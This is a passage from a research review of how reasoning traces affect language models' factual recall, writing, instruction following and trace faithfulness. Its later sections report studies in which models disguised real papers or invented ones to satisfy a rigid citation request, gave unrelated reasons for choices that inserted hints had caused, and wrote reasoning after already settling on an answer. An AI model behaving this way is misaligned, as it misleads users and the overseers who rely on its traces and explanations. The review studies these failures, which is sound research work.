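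Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on the reversed questions and 12 on the others.

The newest models in these recall experiments, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, date from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's thinking can't be turned off completely, so the model may have done some reasoning before the answers counted as "without thinking". If it did, the true effect of thinking is larger than Calderon and colleagues measured. The effect could be smaller for newer models, because models have become better at reasoning without writing it down. Wikipedia is also a favourable test because nearly every model has trained on it. A model may have stored nothing about an obscure company or a local event.

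### Whether the model answers at all

A reasoning trace can change how often a model is wrong without changing its knowledge, by changing how often it attempts an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) measured this by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The study now covers 14 models, up from 12 originally, and ran six of them both with and without thinking. Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure.

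The table gives results on 800 SimpleQA questions, first with thinking off and then with a modest amount of thinking. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4% | 24.5 → 14.9% | 55.4 → 43.7% | 45 → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1% | 82.4 → 40.6% | 2.6 → 37.3% | 15 → 35% |
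| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4% | 29.1 → 48.1% | 58.3 → 29.5% | 30 → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9% | 37.5 → 46.3% | 39.5 → 27.8% | 38 → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3% | 77.1 → 30.0% | 19.1 → 66.7% | 5 → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4% | 48.6 → 33.1% | 47.4 → 63.5% | 8 → 9% |

Only the two GPT-5 models clearly became both more knowledgeable and more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how willingness to answer can drive the error rate:

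wrong answers = share answered × share of those that were wrong
thinking off: 41.7% × 69.8% = 29.1%
thinking on: 70.5% × 68.2% = 48.1%

With thinking, Gemini's answers were about as reliable as before, but it gave many more of them. Its accuracy score nearly doubled, but it also gave many more wrong answers, so it would look much worse on a measure of hallucinations. For Qwen3-8B, thinking cut wrong answers by more than half, mainly because the model refused two-thirds of the questions, and it also got slightly fewer right.

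The instructions account for some of the differences between models. Zhao and colleagues did not tell GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, because both models refused more than 80 percent of the questions when given that instruction. Claude's prompt also told it to use its full token budget when thinking was on, so its two modes differed in wording as well as in thinking. GPT-5's "off" setting was minimal effort, which used no reasoning tokens on average.

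Thinking helped more on FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's score rose from 14.6 to 64.9 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 8.3 to 17.0, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 50.4 to 52.8. Claude may have scored high without a reasoning trace because it wrote the steps in its answer, which the prompt allowed.

Leaving a claim out of a long answer is like refusing to answer a single question. A reasoning trace that made a model more cautious would probably raise precision and lower detail, and one that made it bolder would do the opposite, even if the model recalled nothing new. None of these on/off tests used long answers, so we can't tell from them which effect is more common in a biography.

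### When more thinking stops helping

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, some thinking usually helped compared with none, but more thinking usually didn't help further. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained a few points from low to medium effort and nothing from medium to high. Gemini 2.5 was an exception at its smallest reasoning budgets, because they often cut the reasoning off before it had finished.

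More reasoning often led to more wrong answers. When models reasoned more than eight times as much on SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, but it declined to answer 93.1 percent of the questions it no longer got wrong.

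Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias, in which a model settles on an answer early and then invents support for it. In gpt-oss-20b's failures on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. But the high-effort traces were several times longer, so the wrong answer may have come after more tokens in them. The invented details in individual traces are better evidence. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from guessing that a researcher had won an award "maybe in 2005" to expressing fair confidence in that guess, without any new information.

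There is also a mathematical limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, and Â the model's answer after any amount of thinking. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then:

I(A; Â | c) ≤ I(A; model | c)

Thinking can't tell the model more about the answer than its weights and the question already contain. If there are m equally likely answers, this also limits accuracy:

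chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; model | c) + log 2) / log m

Take a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible dates. If the model has no information about it, I is zero and the chance of error is at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or 88 percent. (A random guess would be wrong 99.7 percent of the time, so the bound is loose.)

This limit explains why thinking can't supply a missing fact, but not why it stops helping with facts the model has stored. GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score by thinking, with the same weights, so its direct answers must have been far below the limit. In practice, we need to know how much of its stored knowledge a model can recall, and the experiments are more informative about that than the theorem.

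A search tool changes the limit because it gives the model new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions with and without search. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

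### Training a model to recall more

Training might teach a model to recall facts it has stored but can't access. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason about factual questions as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning on these questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such training improves recall or just teaches new facts. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions about facts that seemed to be absent from its original training data. They tested it on other kinds of facts that were common in such data but that the model had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these from 0 to 10.1 percent, while ordinary training on the correct answers raised it to only 0.96 percent. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct reached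 7.05 percent with reinforcement learning and 0.64 percent with ordinary training.

The 10.1 percent is unlikely to be luck, because the ordinary training would have benefited from the same luck. Practice on the model's own latest attempts seems to have mattered most. Training on a fixed set of its correct answers gave 2.40 percent, but refreshing the set as the model improved gave 9.62 percent. However, the model still could not recall about 90 percent of the facts, and the experiment compared kinds of training, not answers with and without a reasoning trace.

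Wang and colleagues designed their training method, MARGO, to prevent the losses they had seen on TriviaQA. For each question, the model writes six responses with a reasoning trace and two without. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Training then favours responses that score above the average of all eight.

Suppose both direct answers are right but only three of the six traces lead to a right answer. The average reward is (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25, so a wrong answer after a trace falls 1.25 below the average and a right one is 0.75 above it. If the group contained only traces, half of them leading to right answers, the average would be zero and both distances would be 1. Including direct answers therefore penalises traces that lead to wrong answers more heavily on questions the model can answer without thinking.

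Averaged over six sets of short factual questions, MARGO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in thinking mode from 22.81 to 25.49 percent, and Qwen3-8B's from 27.59 to 29.57. It also reduced the number of questions the models answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. The method depends heavily on the choice of training questions. Wang and colleagues selected questions on which one mode did much better than the other. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B reached only about 22.9 percent, almost the same as before training.

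Wang and colleagues also trained a model that always thinks and one that never does, using the same questions and factual reward for both. The long-answer experiment did not include this comparison. The scores are averages over the six sets.

| Model | Never thinks: before → after training | Always thinks: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.29 → 21.11% | 22.81 → 23.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.72 → 26.70% | 27.59 → 27.92% |

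Models that answered directly gained slightly more from the training than those that wrote a trace, although the models that wrote a trace still scored slightly higher. The gains are all below one point and the answers are short, so we can't infer how much of the 23-point rise on long answers a model could achieve without a trace. The gains do show that a reward for factual accuracy can work when the model doesn't write one.

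## What happens to writing quality and to following instructions?

Training a model to plan in a reasoning trace can improve its long writing, though the size of the gain depends heavily on who judges the writing. Reasoning helps a model follow some types of instructions but hurts with others. For example, it helps a model reach a required word count but makes it more likely to use a comma when told not to. It can also lead a model to satisfy an instruction by making something up.

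### Training a model to plan before it writes

The clearest result in favour of traces comes from Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without instruction tuning, and used reinforcement learning to train two versions of it for long writing. One version had a prompt that asked for a plan in a trace before the text, and the other had a prompt that asked for the text directly. Both could write up to 14,000 tokens. The reward combined three scores with equal weight:

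- The length score is 1 if the text falls within a target range and drops as the text gets shorter or longer than that. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words scores 0.5.
- The writing score comes from a version of Qwen2.5-72B that learned from human preferences between pairs of texts.
- The format score checks the structure of the output and penalises repetition.

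The thinking version started training with a writing score close to zero, well below that of the non-thinking version, but ended with the higher score. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the model having to learn the format first. The thinking version also had a consistently higher length score, which means that its texts were closer to the requested length.

Two tests compare the trained versions. Arena-Write has 100 writing requests, 40 of which call for more than 2,000 words. A judge compares each text with texts from six other models, and the results become an Elo rating, as in chess. WritingBench has 1,200 requests, and a small critic model scores each text from 1 to 10.

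| Test | Judge | Direct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Write, Elo | Qwen2.5-72B | 668 | 1,221 |
| WritingBench, overall | 7B critic model | 8.04 | 8.12 |
| WritingBench, meeting length requirements | 7B critic model | 7.0 | 7.4 |

The thinking version scores higher on both tests, but by very different margins. On the usual Elo scale, its 553-point lead on Arena-Write implies that it would win about 96 percent of direct comparisons. On WritingBench, it leads by less than a tenth of a point. Wu and colleagues point out that a single critic may give strong models nearly the same score, and that WritingBench consists mainly of formal writing, while many real requests are for stories. But they built the writing reward from the same model that judges Arena-Write, so the judge may favor some of the same kinds of writing as the reward. I trust the direction of the result more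 than the size of either lead.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. The two versions ended up with different weights, and the thinking prompt contained a lot of advice that the direct prompt lacked, such as considering the audience, exploring several approaches and revising. Some of the gain could come from that advice.

The finished LongWriter-Zero model is a thinking version with extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. It reached an Elo of 1,447 and scored 8.69 on WritingBench, where GPT-4o scored 8.16. Human annotators compared it only with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, so the human evaluation didn't test whether people prefer the thinking version to the version that answers directly.

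Its lead did not hold up well in another group's tests. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 82.92 out of 100 on WritingBench, slightly below GPT-4o's 83.42. Over three writing tests, it averaged 76.65, while a 7-billion-parameter model simply trained on examples of good writing averaged 82.17. Those examples came from WritingBench's training set, which gave the smaller model an advantage on WritingBench. But the smaller model also won the other two tests, including the creative-writing test, by 70.24 to 61.14.

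Training against a model judge also led LongWriter-Zero to sometimes open with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", add impressive words that the text didn't need, and pad its answers with slightly altered copies of earlier passages. No part of the reward measured whether the text was true.

The reasoning trace stopped getting longer during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that once a plan is good enough, more thinking amounts to drafting the text twice and uses up space.

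### Plans reconstructed from good texts

A model can also learn to plan from examples, but writers rarely publish the thinking behind their work. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, started from finished texts and searched for plans that could have led to them.

They rated a plan by how predictable it made the finished text. With x for the request, r for the plan and y for a text of N tokens, the measure is perplexity:

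perplexity = p(y | x, r)^(−1/N)

If the model gave every token of the text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity means the plan made the text less surprising to the model.

The search starts with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model, writing a rough plan. The model then rewrites one segment of the plan in several ways, and the program keeps whichever version, including the original, gives the lowest perplexity. It repeats this segment by segment until the perplexity is low enough or it runs out of attempts. The rewriting model has access to the finished text and could lower the perplexity by copying parts of it into the plan, so its prompt prohibits this.

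This produced 20,000 traces for stories, essays and other texts. Wang, Que and colleagues mixed them with public traces on maths, code and science, and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the result. They called the new model DeepWriter-8B. On WritingBench it averaged 71.8 over six subject areas, compared with 75.7 for GPT-4o and 60.4 for Claude 3.5, with Claude 3.7 as the judge. (Claude 3.7 also gave its own texts the highest average, 78.7.)

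The researchers then removed parts of the recipe one at a time. LongBench-Write tests the writing of very long texts, and the HelloBench column covers story continuation and similar tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench | WritingBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Without the 20,000 writing examples | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
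| With the rough plans, before the search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| Without phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 87.0 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| With fewer long traces | 90.4 | 84.1 | 69.5 |
| With fewer short traces | 89.3 | 82.2 | 70.1 |

Removing the writing examples lowered scores the most, but it took away the good texts along with their plans. The model might have learned as much from the texts alone, but no ablation tested that. The ablation with rough plans is a better comparison because the requests and texts stayed the same and only the traces got worse. Scores fell by 3 to 8 points on all three tests, so the quality of the plans affected what the model learned. The experiment doesn't show how DeepWriter would write with its trace switched off.

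Phrases of hesitation mattered most in literature and art, where the score fell from 70.6 to 62.0 without them. They may lead the model to drop its first idea, which is useful in fiction.

### Reasoning that doesn't stop

A plan is useless if the model never writes the text, so Wang, Que and colleagues removed traces from their data that still compared options in their last tenth.

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the problem in existing models. Its test has seven tasks with checkable results, such as writing a biography from a list of facts, answering questions about a sales table in a report, and repairing the style of a long program. Each task comes in four lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of output. Smaller reasoning models often copied large chunks of the input into their traces, failed to finish them, and ran out of room for the answer, the same loss Nie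 and colleagues measured on maths problems.

A larger model also sometimes failed to stop reasoning. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, with no separate limit on thinking, and then checked the labels by hand. In 210 cases, or 17 percent of the failures, the model had not stopped reasoning. The most common failure, at 30 percent, was that the model did the easy parts of a request and ignored the harder ones. Invented facts made up only 2 percent, though most of these tasks gave the model little opportunity to invent them.

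Even so, thinking helped Qwen3-32B overall. The table gives scores out of 100, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 52.3 | 49.3 → 50.0 | 42.3 → 44.0 | 34.9 → 36.3 | 45.9 → 45.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7 → 57.7 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 44.6 → 49.5 | 33.8 → 38.5 | 47.7 → 50.7 |

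With thinking, both models did worse on the shortest outputs and better on all the longer ones. This fits the idea that planning helps more when there is more to organise, although two models from one family are limited evidence.

The averages also combine large effects in opposite directions. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 25.0 to 35.7 on the sales reports and from 79.8 to 83.6 on the biographies, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's score on repairing code from 59.1 to 45.4. That task requires the model to reproduce a long program with small corrections, so a trace that copies the program first could easily use up the available space.

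### Which instructions a trace helps with

IFEval is a set of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 300 words". Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models on it with thinking on and off, and scored only the answer. An answer passes if it follows every instruction in the request.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, off → on | Fixed by thinking | Broken by thinking |
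|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.48 → 58.96% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| 4B | 73.01 → 70.61% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 8B | 75.05 → 73.75% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 14B | 76.52 → 75.97% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 32B | 76.16 → 73.94% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

With thinking, the pass rate fell by 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10 to 20 percent of the requests changed outcome. As with the trivia questions, some went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Every model also scored lower with thinking in two further runs with other random seeds.

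Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of instruction by how thinking affected them:

- Five "planning" types mostly gained. They ask for a total number of words, a given frequency of some letter, a minimum number of highlighted sections, a number of placeholders, or a set number of paragraphs with a particular word at the start of one.
- Nine "precision" types lost. They ask the model to write only in capitals or only in lower case, avoid commas, put the whole answer in quotation marks, end with an exact phrase, repeat the request word for word, separate two answers with a given marker, add a postscript, or stay in one language.
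- Eleven other types, such as including certain keywords or using a given number of bullet points, had no consistent direction.

Across the five models, thinking raised the pass rate on planning instructions by 5.3 points and lowered it on precision instructions by 8.5 points. The split is less neat than it appears, because Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results and classed an instruction as "precision" if thinking had lowered its pass rate.

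The better evidence comes from four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, which were not used to form the groups. Thinking raised their pass rates on planning instructions by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered them on precision instructions by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Their overall pass rates still stayed level or rose, by up to 3.33 points. So whether thinking helps a model follow instructions depends partly on the mix of instructions in the test.

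A precision instruction, such as one to avoid commas, is simple to understand but easy to break by accident. If a model has a 1 percent chance of using a comma in each sentence, it will get through ten sentences without one about 90 percent of the time, and through twenty about 82 percent. Longer answers therefore fail more often even if the chance of a slip in each sentence stays the same.

Thinking did make some answers longer. The median length hardly changed in the four larger models, but the average rose in all five, by 11 to 67 words, because a few answers grew a lot. Senthil Kumar therefore compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths:

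| Difference in length allowed | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Up to 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Up to 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Up to 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Most of the loss on precision instructions disappears, leaving about 2 points. Length probably explains a good part of it, but the matching can't show exactly how much because it excludes the answers that thinking changed most. Those answers may have gone wrong for other reasons. For instance, a model that starts to ramble can also stop using the required language.

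Failures didn't seem to come from overlooking the instruction. Senthil Kumar used a model trained for search to rate how closely each trace dealt with the instruction. For planning instructions, the ratings were highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a failure. This suggests that a model can discuss a rule at length and still break it, though the sample is small and the rating is crude.

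### Obeying at the expense of truth

IFEval checks the form of an answer, not whether it is true. That is enough for an instruction about commas, but some instructions can't be followed honestly with what the model knows. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) tested such a case by asking a model for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, because much of the famous work on these topics appeared at conferences. The model had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and could not add any explanation.

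GPT-5.2 ran with no reasoning and with medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash ran at its minimal and high reasoning settings. Twenty students looked up the 250 records from each condition in Google Scholar. The last two rows are calculated from the published results.

| Share of records | GPT-5.2, none → medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 74.8 → 13.2% | 66.0 → 26.0% |
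| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8 → 10.8% | 6.8 → 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0 → 10.8% | 6.0 → 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4 → 65.2% | 21.2 → 49.2% |
| Real paper with accurate details, journal or not | 56.0 → 66.4% | 63.2 → 49.2% |

(For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi gives the share of invented papers as 8.8 percent in one place, but the count of 20 records out of 250 makes it 8.0.)

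With reasoning, both models broke the rule far less often but gave more false records. Together, disguised and invented papers rose from 12.8 to 21.6 percent of GPT-5.2's records and from 12.8 to 24.8 percent of Gemini's. One record listed the Autoformer paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, under the journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with an invented volume, issue and page range. Without reasoning, a model asked for the same kind of list broke the rule by including the similar Informer paper, but gave its correct conference details.

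Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some records, but the table also supports a more favorable reading. Most of the drop in violations came from records with none of the three problems, which suggests that reasoning helped both models name real journal articles. Accurate records also became more common for GPT-5.2, so only Gemini followed instructions more often while becoming less accurate overall.

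Gemini's results show how a score for following instructions can rise while accuracy falls. A program that checked only whether each record claimed to be a journal article would report a rise from 34 to 74 percent, counting every disguised or invented paper as a success, even though the share of accurate records fell by 14 points. An honest answer such as "I know only six journal articles on this" would fail the same check. GPT-4o similarly overlooked errors when it preferred QwQ's less accurate answers.

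False records of this kind are also harder to catch than wholly invented ones. Someone who searches for the title will find a real paper by the right people and may not check where it appeared.

The test didn't let the models respond honestly by leaving a field blank, offering fewer records or explaining a problem. Niimi recommends that developers allow such answers, though the experiment didn't test whether this would help. It also didn't examine the reasoning traces, so we can't tell whether the models knowingly changed the details or misremembered them when required to name a journal.

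### Deleting earlier traces

In a long conversation or agent task, the model may write a new trace at every turn. Software often deletes the old ones to save space, or because one company's models can't read another's encrypted traces. DeepSeek tells developers to discard old traces, while OpenAI recommends keeping them.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured how deleting earlier reasoning traces affected eight open-weight models. The models worked through tasks of two to eight turns that required calling software tools, and an official program checked the result. In one condition, the model could see all its earlier traces. In another, the researchers deleted the traces from every previous turn but kept the model's actions, their results and the current turn's trace. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

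The results ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3. Model size doesn't explain this range, because the 32-billion-parameter models alone covered almost all of it. A model that keeps its plan or intermediate results only in its trace would have to work them out again after a deletion, while one that puts everything important in its visible messages would lose little. A developer can tell which kind they have by running the same tasks with and without the old traces.

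In a smaller test on the same family of tasks, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping old traces improved the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 percent. The scores were averaged over three seeds, and changing the seed alone could shift a score by up to 3 percent. Changing the format of the conversation history made a larger difference, of 6 to 8 percent.

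These are tool tasks, so the effect on prose could be smaller or larger. A model revising a report over many turns has access to the current draft, but its reasons for leaving something out may have been recorded only in a reasoning trace that was later deleted.

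## Does the answer follow the trace, and what does pressure on the trace do?

A model's answer usually depends on its reasoning trace, at least on questions that it can't answer straight away. But when asked to explain its answer, a model often gives a reason unrelated to the trace. On some tasks, the model seems to settle on an answer long before the trace reaches it. Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its trace can make the trace a worse record of what the model does.

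### Inserting a reason into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a trace influences the answer and whether the model reports that influence. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there is one item that models include nearly every time, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

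They then put a short hint at the start of the model's trace, written in the first person so that the model would continue from it as its own text. The hint ruled out the usual item and gave a reason. Extreme hints were absurd and hostile, such as "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN. I HATE HUMAN." Plausible hints gave milder reasons, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

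Three models answered each request 100 times without a hint, 100 times with the extreme hint and 100 times with the plausible hint, for a total of 45,000 lists. The table shows the share of lists that included the usual item.

| Model | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

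The request was the same in all three conditions, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This is strong evidence that a decision written in the trace carries over into the answer, but weaker evidence that the reason given in a hint matters, because every hint also contains an order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme hints more often than the plausible ones, perhaps because the extreme hints use "must" and repeat the ban in capitals, while the plausible ones use "should".

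The position of the hint also mattered. In a small case study by Hao and colleagues, the model treated a hint in the user's message as the user's request, but treated the same hint in the trace as its own decision.

### Whether the model reports the reason

After each list written with a hint, Hao and colleagues asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. A language model then judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table gives the share of replies that did both.

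| Model | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

On average, the models failed to acknowledge the extreme hints in 92 percent of cases and the plausible ones in 60 percent. They usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

These rates somewhat understate how often models acknowledged a hint they had followed, because the 30,000 replies include cases where the model listed the item anyway and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4 percent of its lists with plausible hints. If all its acknowledgements came from those lists, it acknowledged the hint in 63 percent of them (35.3 / 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only to 7 percent, so the main finding holds.

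The large gap between the two kinds of hint suggests that the models could often report the reason but tended not to when it was offensive. Training against hateful text might discourage a model from repeating "I hate human" to a user, even as a confession. Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during its explanations resembled patterns associated with flattery more than those associated with malice or dishonesty. The correlations they give (up to 0.56 for flattery) are the highest for any of the 50 items, so they are weak evidence about a typical explanation.

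Here the trace contained the real cause of the omission, but the explanation the model gave afterwards was unfaithful. The result therefore doesn't prove that traces are unfaithful, and a user would have learned more from reading the trace than from asking the model. If software deletes old traces between turns, the model can't look up its reason when the user asks.

### Cutting, corrupting and swapping traces

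Researchers can also damage a trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting traces short and by inserting mistakes, and later studies have built on both tests. If the answer stays the same whatever the damage, the model probably didn't rely on the trace.

Cutting a trace short and inserting a mistake into it can give conflicting results about whether the answer depends on the trace. Suppose a model works out a sum in the first half of its trace and checks it in the second. Cutting off the second half would leave the answer unchanged, even though the model needed the first half. Inserting a mistake into the first half might well change the answer, unless the model noticed and corrected it.

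*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to Qwen3 models and to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models relied on their traces less in English than in other languages, and larger models relied on them less than smaller ones. This is probably because a large model working in English can answer more questions without writing out any steps.

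Zhao and colleagues also changed the language of the trace while keeping the question the same. They first asked the model to think in the language of the question, but this often had no effect because models tend to reason in English. They then started the trace with a sentence in the intended language, and the model usually continued in it. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on a translated version of MMLU.

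| Language of the question | Share of trace in that language, asked → started | Accuracy, asked → started |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 7 → 91% | 42 → 20% |
| Swahili | 2 → 96% | 48 → 24% |
| English | 96 → 96% | 77 → 71% |

In English, the opening sentence didn't change the language of the trace, and accuracy fell by 6 points. In Yoruba and Swahili, accuracy fell by 22 and 24 points, so most of the loss there probably came from reasoning in a language the model handles poorly. But when the same method moved Qwen3-32B's reasoning into Bengali, its accuracy on Bengali questions rose from 51 to 65 percent.

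The trace alone doesn't determine the answer, though. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same traces but changed the language of the question, its accuracy still varied.

Ballon and colleagues cut traces into tenths and found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose most steeply in the last 40 percent of the trace. If the models had settled on their answers at the start, the later parts would have made little difference.

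Longer failed traces were also harder to overcome. When a second model was given four-fifths of a failed trace instead of one-fifth, its accuracy fell from 21–34 percent to 16–25 percent if it had to answer immediately, and from 43–68 percent to 26–50 percent if it could reason further first. Part of this decline must come from the choice of questions, since those the first model still got wrong near the end of its trace were probably harder.

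A model's confidence doesn't show whether its trace has gone wrong. Ballon and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to its preferred answer rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones. On MMLU-Pro, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank for most of the models.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In post-hoc rationalisation, the model reaches its answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. Such a trace can be correct and convincing, but it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

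Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of the trace, they used a technique called the logit lens to convert the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the trace had already stated that answer.

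The two agreed on 61.9 percent of steps, but agreement varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the models, it was 78 percent on GPQA Diamond and only 27 percent on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. This fits the trace-cutting results, in which Ballon and colleagues saw answers on GPQA Diamond still changing late in the trace. Post-hoc rationalisation seems much more common on some kinds of problems than on others.

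Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common type, 58 percent of the total, was steps during which the model's probability for the answer barely changed. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model produces after it has committed to an answer. They add that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is nearly true by definition, because they selected steps where the probability was stable.

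Two interventions give better evidence. Replacing the text of purely "confabulated" steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the trace at one of these confabulated steps also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This might partly reflect position, because steps after commitment tend to come later, so cutting there leaves more of the trace intact. I find the replacement result more convincing, and it suggests that models can write a lot of reasoning-like text that has no effect on the answer.

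The steps before the model commits to an answer may still have helped it reach that answer. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved 98.3 percent of the ProsQA problems, although the timing of its commitment matched its trace on only 33 percent of steps. Across 35 combinations of model and task, traces tended to raise accuracy more where the timing matched less (correlation −0.42), but this pattern depends heavily on ProsQA.

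The method is also limited because it tracks only the correct answer. It would count a model that had settled early on a wrong answer as uncommitted.

### Measuring traces written to fit an answer

Researchers sometimes produce post-hoc reasoning on purpose. When they have good answers but no traces to train on, they show a model the question and the answer and ask for reasoning that connects them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this set-up in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* and proposed three scores to measure how strongly a known answer shapes a trace.

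The lexical score measures copying. It uses ROUGE-L to work out how much of the answer's wording already appears in the trace.

The entropic score looks at how uncertain the model is about its next token. In ordinary reasoning, uncertainty tends to be high while the model explores and low once it has reached a conclusion. Peng and colleagues expect a trace written towards a known answer to be flatter overall but to jump around more from step to step. With V for the variance of uncertainty across the steps (after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1), and c for the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes divided by their average size, the score is:

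entropic score = √[ 1 / (1 + V / 0.1) · c / (1 + c) ]

The probabilistic score measures how much the trace gives away. For an answer y of N tokens, it is:

probabilistic score = (1 / N) · log₂ [ p(y | x, r) / p(y | x) ]

If a trace makes a ten-token answer about a million times (2²⁰) more probable, the score is 20 bits divided by 10 tokens, or 2 bits per token.

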